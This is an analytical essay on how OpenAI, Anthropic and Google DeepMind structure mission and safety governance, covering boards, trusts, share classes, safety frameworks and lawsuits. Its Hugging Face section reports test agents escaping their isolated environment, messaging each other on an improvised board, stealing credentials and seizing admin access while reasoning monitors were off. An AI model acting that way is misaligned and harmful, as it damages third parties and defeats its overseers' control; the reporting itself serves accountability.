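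On board governance, the coalition's verdict was that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". That seems fair. Several of its supporting claims go too far, though:

- It wrote that OpenAI added Christiano "at the last minute". He joined almost seven weeks before the deadline, although also seven weeks after the July incident became public, which may have hurried things along.
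- It wrote that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. Two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, were gone by the end of 2024. That leaves Mission Alignment and Preparedness, the team that tested for dangerous capabilities.
- It wrote that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission. The article it cites, by Gioino, is about the wording of OpenAI's tax returns, not the certificate that the attorneys general enforce.
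- It called the directors' outside interests "a pattern of self-dealing". The stakes and contracts are real, but they don't show whether the directors concerned took part in approving the deals. OpenAI has not published its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't settle the question either way.

The loss of the Preparedness team is the most worrying item left on the list. The coalition says OpenAI dissolved the team just before the incident that its work might have helped prevent.

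### A richer Foundation

Investors accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion in the autumn of 2026, which would make the Foundation's stake worth about $275 billion, more than twice its value a year earlier. This assumes the Foundation still owns about 22% of the company, as Not For Private Gain estimated after the March funding round.

In March OpenAI said the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. This is part of a longer-term $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means helping society cope with the risks of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the resilience program.

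Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation is spending too slowly. One billion dollars is less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth, while the law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year. Altman told Time magazine in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. On that timetable, the Foundation has little time to prepare people for it.

The endowment has grown because investors are enthusiastic about OpenAI. That growth helps fund the Foundation's grants, but it isn't evidence that the Foundation controls the company. It also makes exercising control more expensive. If halting a release cut OpenAI's valuation by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on paper, fourteen times what it planned to spend in its first year.

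The Foundation may also lose part of its stake to the US government. In July OpenAI reportedly proposed that several AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares. It has not said whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from the Foundation's. If the shares came from the Foundation, a charity would be giving up its assets to gain goodwill that benefits every other shareholder.

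### The Hugging Face incident

The agreements faced their hardest test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got out. About 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Over two and a half days, they ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

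OpenAI learned that its models were responsible about a week later, after Hugging Face had reported the attack. But Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's own technical report and on statements by its researchers, found that there had been signs of trouble for two months:

- **May 12:** agents started exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Staff noticed this in May but did not understand its importance.
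- **June 27:** OpenAI's incident responders traced suspicious activity to the tests. They advised that stopping the tests "was not required".
- **July 4:** agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

OpenAI had publicly stressed how important it was to monitor AI systems used inside the company. It later admitted the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

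Not For Private Gain could not find out what part the SSC played, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. Either the committee knew and misjudged the danger by letting the tests go on, or it didn't know and its rights to information were too weak. Kolter is entitled to everything the company's directors receive, but a warning that never gets past the security team would not reach him.

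The incident also exposed a gap in the agreements. The rule that only the mission counts on safety questions applies to directors, but employees decided to continue the tests in June and resume them in July. The power to halt a release did not help either, because OpenAI had not released these models. The SSC's general authority covers the company's safety practices in developing models as well as deploying them, so the committee could have required working monitors for such tests beforehand. But a part-time committee would need technical staff to discover that the monitors were off.

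Not For Private Gain marked the mission-only rule as "potentially noncompliant" because of the incident. That is a reasonable suspicion, but an accident doesn't show that any director put profit first. Showing that would require the board's records, or evidence that managers kept the tests going to meet a launch date.

OpenAI has called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI. On August 26, it published its technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's own inquiry. This gives the committee a role after the attack, but the inquiry is meant to find out who missed the warnings, and the committee's directors may be among them.

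Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also got into other organizations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious of the three. It attributes the other two to test environments that an outside contractor had misconfigured, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs, coordinated on a large scale and affected the training of a model still in development.

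### Pauses, reforms and a weaker safety framework

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused a significant part of the training and testing of its next model, Astra, until it could meet stricter security rules. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

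OpenAI also asked for tougher laws, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The request included independent audits and shutdown controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would start examining its models and monitoring systems from inside the company.

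The pauses are the strongest sign so far that OpenAI will make real sacrifices for safety. Idle computing power is very expensive for a company losing billions of dollars a quarter, and competitors kept working. But nothing public suggests that the Foundation ordered either pause. Managers at a company not controlled by a charity could have reacted the same way to an embarrassing break-in, so the pauses are better evidence about OpenAI's managers than about nonprofit control.

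OpenAI had meanwhile made its written safety commitments harder to rely on. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it decides whether a model is safe to develop and release. The company promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 the latest version was 17 months old. That version had no safeguards for a model with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. Astra reached that level before the safeguards were added, so OpenAI had to work them out as it went along, and promised to update the framework afterward.

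In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and SB 53, California's AI safety law. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
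|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |
| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| A model reaches a critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No such promise |
| Consequence of a breach | Mainly bad publicity | Fines under SB 53 |

SB 53 was supposed to make voluntary promises enforceable, and to some extent it has. But it also gives a company a reason to promise less in the document it can be fined for violating. The Hugging Face attack came from models OpenAI was still testing internally, which the newer framework mostly doesn't cover.

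The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind *The OpenAI Files*, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 in February 2026 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself had rated as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against misbehavior by such a model. OpenAI denied the violation (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work on its own for long periods. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have settled such a dispute by declaring what its framework meant. Now a court could reject OpenAI's interpretation, but only if the attorney general brings a case.

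### California sues the company and the charity

State officials responded quickly to the Hugging Face attack. Fifteen Republican attorneys general told Altman to keep all relevant records and halt certain high-risk tests, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained in a letter from several states that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its isolated environment was actually isolated.

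Bonta had an agreement with OpenAI that the other states lacked, but he used ordinary investigative tools. He opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he served a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta named both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants in the complaint. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had everything under control. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he says it refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas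 mostly with public information and "self-serving blog posts".

That last accusation reflects badly on the 2025 agreement. Its quarterly meetings should have alerted the state's lawyers to problems like these early. If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI was not forthcoming despite these meetings, even after an attack that the whole industry knew about.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and public nuisance law, which lets officials act against something that endangers the community at large. Neither law depends on OpenAI having a charitable purpose, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against a company without one.

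Bonta had several practical reasons to leave charity law out. To win a charity case, the state would have to prove that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duties, which would take board records and evidence of what each director knew. A case about misleading the public can start by comparing OpenAI's published assurances with what happened. Charity law's remedies work well for removing directors and protecting assets, but Bonta wants to change how a business tests its products. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he is asking a judge to order those changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. The company also never signed the 2025 agreement, but the laws Bonta is using apply to it directly.

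Bonta may also have had a political reason not to bring a charity case. When the restructuring went through, the California Department of Justice quoted him as saying that his concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized". A year later he accused OpenAI of "time and again prioritizing growth and rapid development over safety". In a charity case, OpenAI could have asked why he had approved the structure, and he would have had to argue that the Foundation's supervision, which he had negotiated, had failed. There is no proof that this influenced him.

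MLex (2026) reported doubts about whether the consumer protection law Bonta chose suits an accident in internal testing, because nobody had bought the models involved. Bonta has responded by focusing on what OpenAI told its customers and the public about its safeguards. His nuisance claim doesn't depend on anyone having bought the models, but he will have to persuade a court that careless AI testing endangers the public in the way nuisance law requires.

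Naming the Foundation could also lead a court to order it to pay penalties for a failure to protect the public, using money meant to benefit humanity. But leaving it out would have let the body with the most authority over OpenAI's safety avoid being held accountable.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support part of this. But OpenAI is the only one of the three whose structure is legally supposed to put safety above profit, and the comparison doesn't explain why it resumed the tests in July.

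### The planned share offering

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. The Sacramento Bee noted that the verdict against Musk had made a listing easier, but other obstacles have since appeared. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to look into Altman's business dealings before a listing. A House of Representatives committee is also investigating those dealings.

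A listing would put new pressure on the Foundation to give up its special stock, though it can refuse. The SSC's approval right is less secure because it comes from an unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right would also survive a listing.

Going public could help OpenAI's critics in other ways. The company would have to describe its share classes and its dealings with directors' other businesses in a public filing, with legal penalties for misleading investors. As at Anthropic, stockholders would also need a much smaller stake to sue the directors for neglecting the mission. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the required stake would fall from about $25 billion to $2 million.

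## Does Anthropic's trust protect its mission from shareholders?

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to protect its mission from shareholders. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. No charity controls Anthropic, and it has no agreement with a state attorney general. Since its share offering in November 2026, people who buy its stock on the market cannot outvote the trust. The founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, and so far the founders have had more say than the trustees in how much the company gives up for its mission.

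### How the trust works

When Anthropic explained the trust in 2023, it started from the economic problem that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm its business does them, but the general public can't. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on people who had never dealt with the company. Yet only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, even at a public benefit corporation.

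At the end of a 2023 funding round, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to add Class T stock, which pays nothing and which only the trust holds. The stock lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number was to rise as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Investors in that round and later ones got one seat of their own.

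The company must also warn the trust before certain major steps. The forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. A warning gives the trustees time to act through the directors they have chosen.

The trustees do not manage the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected them to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether its leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's 2026 prospectus still gave them no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade their directors to vote against it, or replace them with people who would.

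The trustees also don't have to put the mission first. The LTBT is a purpose trust, meaning it serves an aim rather than named beneficiaries. Its trustees must ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" stockholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trustee who accepted a risky release for the sake of the business could fairly claim to have fulfilled that duty. The OpenAI Foundation's directors, by contrast, owe their duty only to a charitable purpose.

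Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the arrangement to others. It expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement, but it let "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders change the trust or its powers without that agreement. The required majorities would grow as the trust gained seats, because mistakes in the design would be less likely by then and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic did not say how large the majorities had to be.

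### The trustees and their late appointments

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe. Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, led organizations working in global development, effective altruism and health. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. But when Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined them, Anthropic noted that trustees make this choice "in consultation with Anthropic".

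By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five trustees left. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Fontaine. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic had announced earlier, was no longer listed.

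Unlike Christiano, none of these four made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People like Bernanke don't owe their reputations to Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to dismiss a director. But they would need someone else to tell them that a model was dangerous, and most of the people who could tell them are Anthropic employees. Forum researchers have suggested that the trust hire its own technical staff, who would hold no equity and whom Anthropic could not fire.

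The trust has also been slow to fill its seats on the board. According to a schedule quoted in a comment on the 2024 forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust had chosen one of five directors and was due to choose a second in July 2024 and a third, which would have given it a majority, that November. It did not appoint its second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, until May 2025.

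In its first three years, the trust had a working majority on Anthropic's board for only a few weeks. Its appointees first became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, took the fourth of its seats on a board that had grown to seven. The next month Jay Kreps, the first director the trust had appointed, resigned. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and loops reports that Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie. Kreps's seat was still empty in early October.

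This did not break a promise, because Anthropic had set an outer limit of four years in 2023. Still, an unfilled seat reduces the trustees' influence, even without any action by stockholders. The board approved important changes to Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026, before the trust had a majority.

### Researchers ask to see the agreement

Outside researchers worried from the start about the stockholders' power to override the trust. The 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had published a description of the trust but not its governing agreement. If the supermajority needed to override the trust was small, or a few large investors could reach it on their own, the trustees would keep their powers only as long as those investors approved.

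In the comments under the post, one reader assumed that Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust, since otherwise they would not have invested. Another replied that investors often accept a real chance of losing everything if the expected return is high, and that they might think a long pause unlikely. The reply seems stronger, because Microsoft put billions into OpenAI while a charity controlled it, and the charity's board did once use its power.

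AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined the company's founding document and concluded that nobody could assess the override without knowing the thresholds, who held the voting shares and how that could change. It also described one vague provision as sounding like a straightforward way for stockholders to subvert the trust.

In October 2026, loops read a newer version of the certificate, which Anthropic had amended in September, and found no clause that let other stockholders overrule the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes of stock. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement. The certificate also referred to a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust could appoint. In the post, loops asked Anthropic to publish both agreements.

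Defenders of the arrangement on the same forums said that trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic released it, and that the company consulted them on changes to its safety policy. They described the trust as a backstop to keep the company on its mission, not a management team. If these accounts are right, the trustees are better informed than critics feared, but that doesn't establish who can overrule them.

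On October 26, less than three weeks after loops's post, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it as one of 33 exhibits. Researchers had asked for the agreement for years, but the IPO probably explains the timing. A company selling shares to the public must disclose the agreements that determine who controls it, and investors would have insisted on seeing this one.

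Anthropic went beyond the disclosure the law requires of a PBC by publishing its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which Daniela Amodei, the company's president, promises to publish one every year. The report ends with a commentary from the trust. But the company assesses itself under headings it chose, so the report is more useful as a list of aims to check the company against than as a judgment of how well it has done.

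### What the share offering changed

Until 2026, Anthropic's founders had no special voting rights. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them some, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The prospectus set out five classes of stock, most of which exist to distribute votes.

| Who | Stock | What they decide |
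|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | Class A, one vote per share | Up to 49.9% of general votes, which normally cannot change the result |
| The seven founders | One Class F share | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of every director the trust does not choose |
| Employees other than founders | Class E | A few specified matters; with the founders, they can overrule the trust |
| The trust | One Class T share | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
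| Business partners, mainly Amazon and Google | Class N | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Class E, F and T stock carries no right to profits. Class A and Class N stock carries equal rights to them.

The founders' control no longer depends on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly 10% of Anthropic. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of its general votes. Issuing new Class A shares doesn't dilute their share of the votes either.

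The seven founders jointly own a company that holds the Class F share. A majority of them normally decides how the company votes, so four founders can control the share. If they can't agree, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, and only then would the public's votes matter much. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Founder control is common among technology companies. According to data Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because its founders can't choose most of the board.

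But the trust may not be free to choose a board majority on its own either. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that one of the trust's seats carries additional approval requirements. On a seven-member board, where the trust chooses four directors, it could fill only three seats by itself.

The offering reduced outside investors' formal power. Previously, holders of preferred stock elected one director, and large investors could hope to join a supermajority that changed the trust. Now the founders' share decides elections for every seat the trust doesn't fill. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

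The trust's powers made the board less independent of management in one respect. Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which need not have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on the committee.

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has no executives. The trust appointed both of its members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Fan and Nguyen propose in a law review article that corporate law require such a committee at AI startups. Sharma describes the committee's role as helping to oversee the safety and security of models. That is a weaker role than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release by itself.

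### Who can overrule the trust?

Public shareholders cannot overrule the trust, and neither can Amazon or Google with their Class N stock. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule it if the employees agree. The founders would vote through their Class F share, which normally requires the agreement of four of the seven founders, and the employees would vote through Class E stock. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that Class E stock votes only on "certain limited matters". In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described Class E stock as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

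In November 2023, OpenAI's leader and staff together defeated its board by threatening to leave. A similar group at Anthropic could use a vote instead. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute and most of the staff took his side, the founders and employees could change the trust without anyone resigning.

This is better than a mass resignation in some ways, because the process has rules and the company would survive it. The employees' vote could also protect the mission, because founders who wanted to weaken the trust for money would first have to persuade the staff. But nearly all of those employees own shares whose value depends on the next few models, so if the trust delayed one, the employees voting on it would lose money.

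An employee who joins a competitor loses their Class E stock, according to Rijo. The rule stops rivals from gaining a say in Anthropic's affairs. But a researcher who resigns over safety and joins another lab also loses their vote on the trust's future, while colleagues content with the company's direction keep theirs.

Outsiders also have little power to enforce the trust agreement. The company, the trustees and the holder of the founders' share can enforce its terms. Other stockholders can sue to make the trustees do their job only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year and keep that stake until the lawsuit ends, as Sharma explains. At Anthropic's listing value of about $1.5 trillion, such a stake would cost on the order of $100 billion, whereas someone with $2 million of stock can sue the directors.

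When the founders leave and the Class F share disappears, Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic. The board will also divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so anyone who wins control of the general vote would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors elected that way. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock passing to someone with no duty to the mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, though these are loose at any PBC.

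### Pressure that needs no votes

The new share classes protect Anthropic from shareholder votes, but its biggest backers can also put pressure on it through contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Amazon's money also depends on milestones. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% for those issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. If Anthropic delayed a model and missed a target, it might lose funding even if nobody had voted against the delay.

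Anthropic's own commitments to pay for computing power are a heavier burden. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts them at $895.4 billion, based on the amended prospectus of November 2. That is about 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The ratio is nearly the same as OpenAI's, though Anthropic has much more cash.

Sharma sensibly proposes that, before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the effect on cash and executives' pay. If the company couldn't survive the delay, its directors' right to order one would mean little. With the money from its offering, Anthropic could very probably afford 90 days, but a year would be much harder.

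### The pause that became conditional

Anthropic made its most specific safety promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), not in the trust or its certificate. The RSP, a voluntary policy first published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Each level required stronger security and safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could meet those requirements, and to resume only once it had caught up.

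The promise was valuable because it didn't depend on anyone else. Investors knew in advance that the company might stop, and staff could point to a written rule if managers hesitated. Anthropic also hoped competitors would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own safety frameworks.

Anthropic then weakened it in stages. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that needed the third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Critics objected that a company should not relax a standard just before it takes effect.

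The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. It would still delay development if it had a clear lead over its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards.

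Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the change in Time magazine, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. The company's fuller case was that a careful lab has to stay at the frontier to do any good, which is close to OpenAI's argument for raising capital. Governments had not passed the strong laws Anthropic had hoped for when it wrote the first version. Anthropic also said that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was less clear than it had expected, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without government help.

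Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Other critics said the old promise had been meant for exactly this situation, since a lab needs a written commitment to pause only when pausing is hard.

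That complaint is persuasive. In 2023 Anthropic already knew that it had competitors and that governments might not act, and it promised to pause anyway. The new condition is also unlikely to apply when several labs are close together, as they have been throughout 2026, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a clear lead. OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment has a similar weakness. But Anthropic's argument has some merit. If a pause would let less careful companies take the lead, keeping the promise could make the world less safe. Openly changing a rule is also more honest than keeping one the company doesn't intend to follow.

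The trust did not prevent the change. Amendments needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first. Directors appointed by the trust held half of the occupied seats. No trustee is known to have objected publicly. The trustees may have agreed with the reasoning, and a duty to balance interests would easily allow that.

Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether Anthropic has assessed a model's risks properly and can proceed. But Sharma points out that the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create. This gives the trustees a direct veto when Anthropic uses competitive pressure to justify proceeding. The veto gives them more power over a particular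 model than their Class T stock does, but the policy is voluntary and Anthropic has already rewritten it several times.

Anthropic has since put its hopes in joint action. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if other labs don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. In his view, the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to look as much as possible like a normal business to investors.

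### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same week that it gave up the unilateral pause, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department, although refusing could have cost it far more than its contract with the department. That contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

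Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026 to agree and threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it didn't. That label is normally used for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. The day before the deadline, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic could not in good conscience accept. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would apply the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

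The contract was worth at most about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The label was a bigger threat, because companies that work for the military, including many of Anthropic's customers, might have had to stop using Claude in that work. When Anthropic sued in March, it told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked those actions later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

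The refusal seems to have done Anthropic's business little lasting harm. Its first-half revenue was about 14 times that of a year earlier, and in late September Amodei appeared with Trump and other AI executives at a White House briefing. Many customers and researchers also admired the company for refusing, which may have helped it recruit. But nobody could have counted on this in February, so Amodei took a commercial risk by refusing.

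Anthropic's PBC status helped a little to make the refusal possible, because directors could weigh concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons against revenue with less fear of a stockholder lawsuit. The trust had no authority over contracts, and its appointees were not yet a majority of the board. The founders did not yet have their 50.1% of the vote, because the Class F share came only with the listing. Investors had more formal power over Anthropic in February than they have now, but they did not stop the refusal.

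Amodei and his colleagues are a better explanation for why Anthropic didn't give in. They had left OpenAI over safety and had written the two limits, and their employees largely supported them. OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to oppose their board in 2023, but many Anthropic employees had joined because of the company's principles, and giving in might have driven some of them away.

The decision also differed from a pause because Anthropic gave up a customer but kept training and selling its models, so it didn't fall behind its competitors. Its leaders were willing to lose revenue over how a buyer used Claude, but that same week they decided they would not stop development alone.

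The share offering now protects leaders who make that kind of choice from stockholders who object, and it would protect them equally if they made the opposite choice. If Amodei had accepted the department's terms, the trustees could have advised against it and, if that failed, replaced their own directors one by one. They could not have cancelled the contract.

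## What can pressure achieve at companies with no binding mission?

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its AI models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose", the kind of contract Anthropic had refused. Hundreds of Google's staff objected. Google DeepMind has no charity or trust to hold it to its promise to build AI responsibly, and neither does xAI. People who think either company has broken its word can only persuade it, embarrass it or leave. They have won some changes this way, but most required the companies to give up little.

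### DeepMind's search for independence

When Google bought the London lab DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology, The Guardian reported. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over the Pentagon contract, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google also explicitly promised DeepMind's founders, as part of the sale, that it would never use their AI for military purposes.

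The public learned about the board only from a leak. For years afterward, DeepMind would not tell The Guardian who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. If Google had ignored the board's advice, nobody outside would have known. The promise about military use, a condition of the sale, was weak because the sellers were best placed to enforce it and they now worked for Google.

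DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google already owned the lab, so the managers had little to offer in return for independence.

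Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, came to think the structure had been the wrong goal. Turner quotes *The Infinity Machine*, a book about the lab, in which Hassabis argues that a board set up to protect safety would probably make the wrong decision when it mattered most, and that rules written years ahead will probably set limits in the wrong places. He decided instead to earn Google's trust and have a say when a safety question came up.

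Turner accepts that a board might fail in a crisis, but points out that an executive taking part in the decision faces the same crisis with worse incentives. The executive owns shares, has friends among the people who want the deal, and does not have to explain the decision to anyone outside. Hassabis's approach is also limited because he runs only a division of Google. Dario Amodei could refuse the Defense Department himself at Anthropic, but at Google the decision belonged to Sundar Pichai, who runs the whole company.

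### A weapons pledge, written and withdrawn

Google made its most specific ethical commitment under pressure from its staff. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google abandoned the project. It then published a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Turner credits the principles with Google's decision later that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. If he is right, the protest also led Google to give up its chance at a contract much larger than Project Maven.

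Google's principles were still only a voluntary policy. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the workforce, signed a letter protesting Google's military contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They argued that Google was violating the principles by selling AI and cloud services to militaries, including Israel's, and asked it to end those contracts. There is no sign that it ended any. On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Google had also fired the leaders of the ethics team it built after Project Maven, The Next Web reported.

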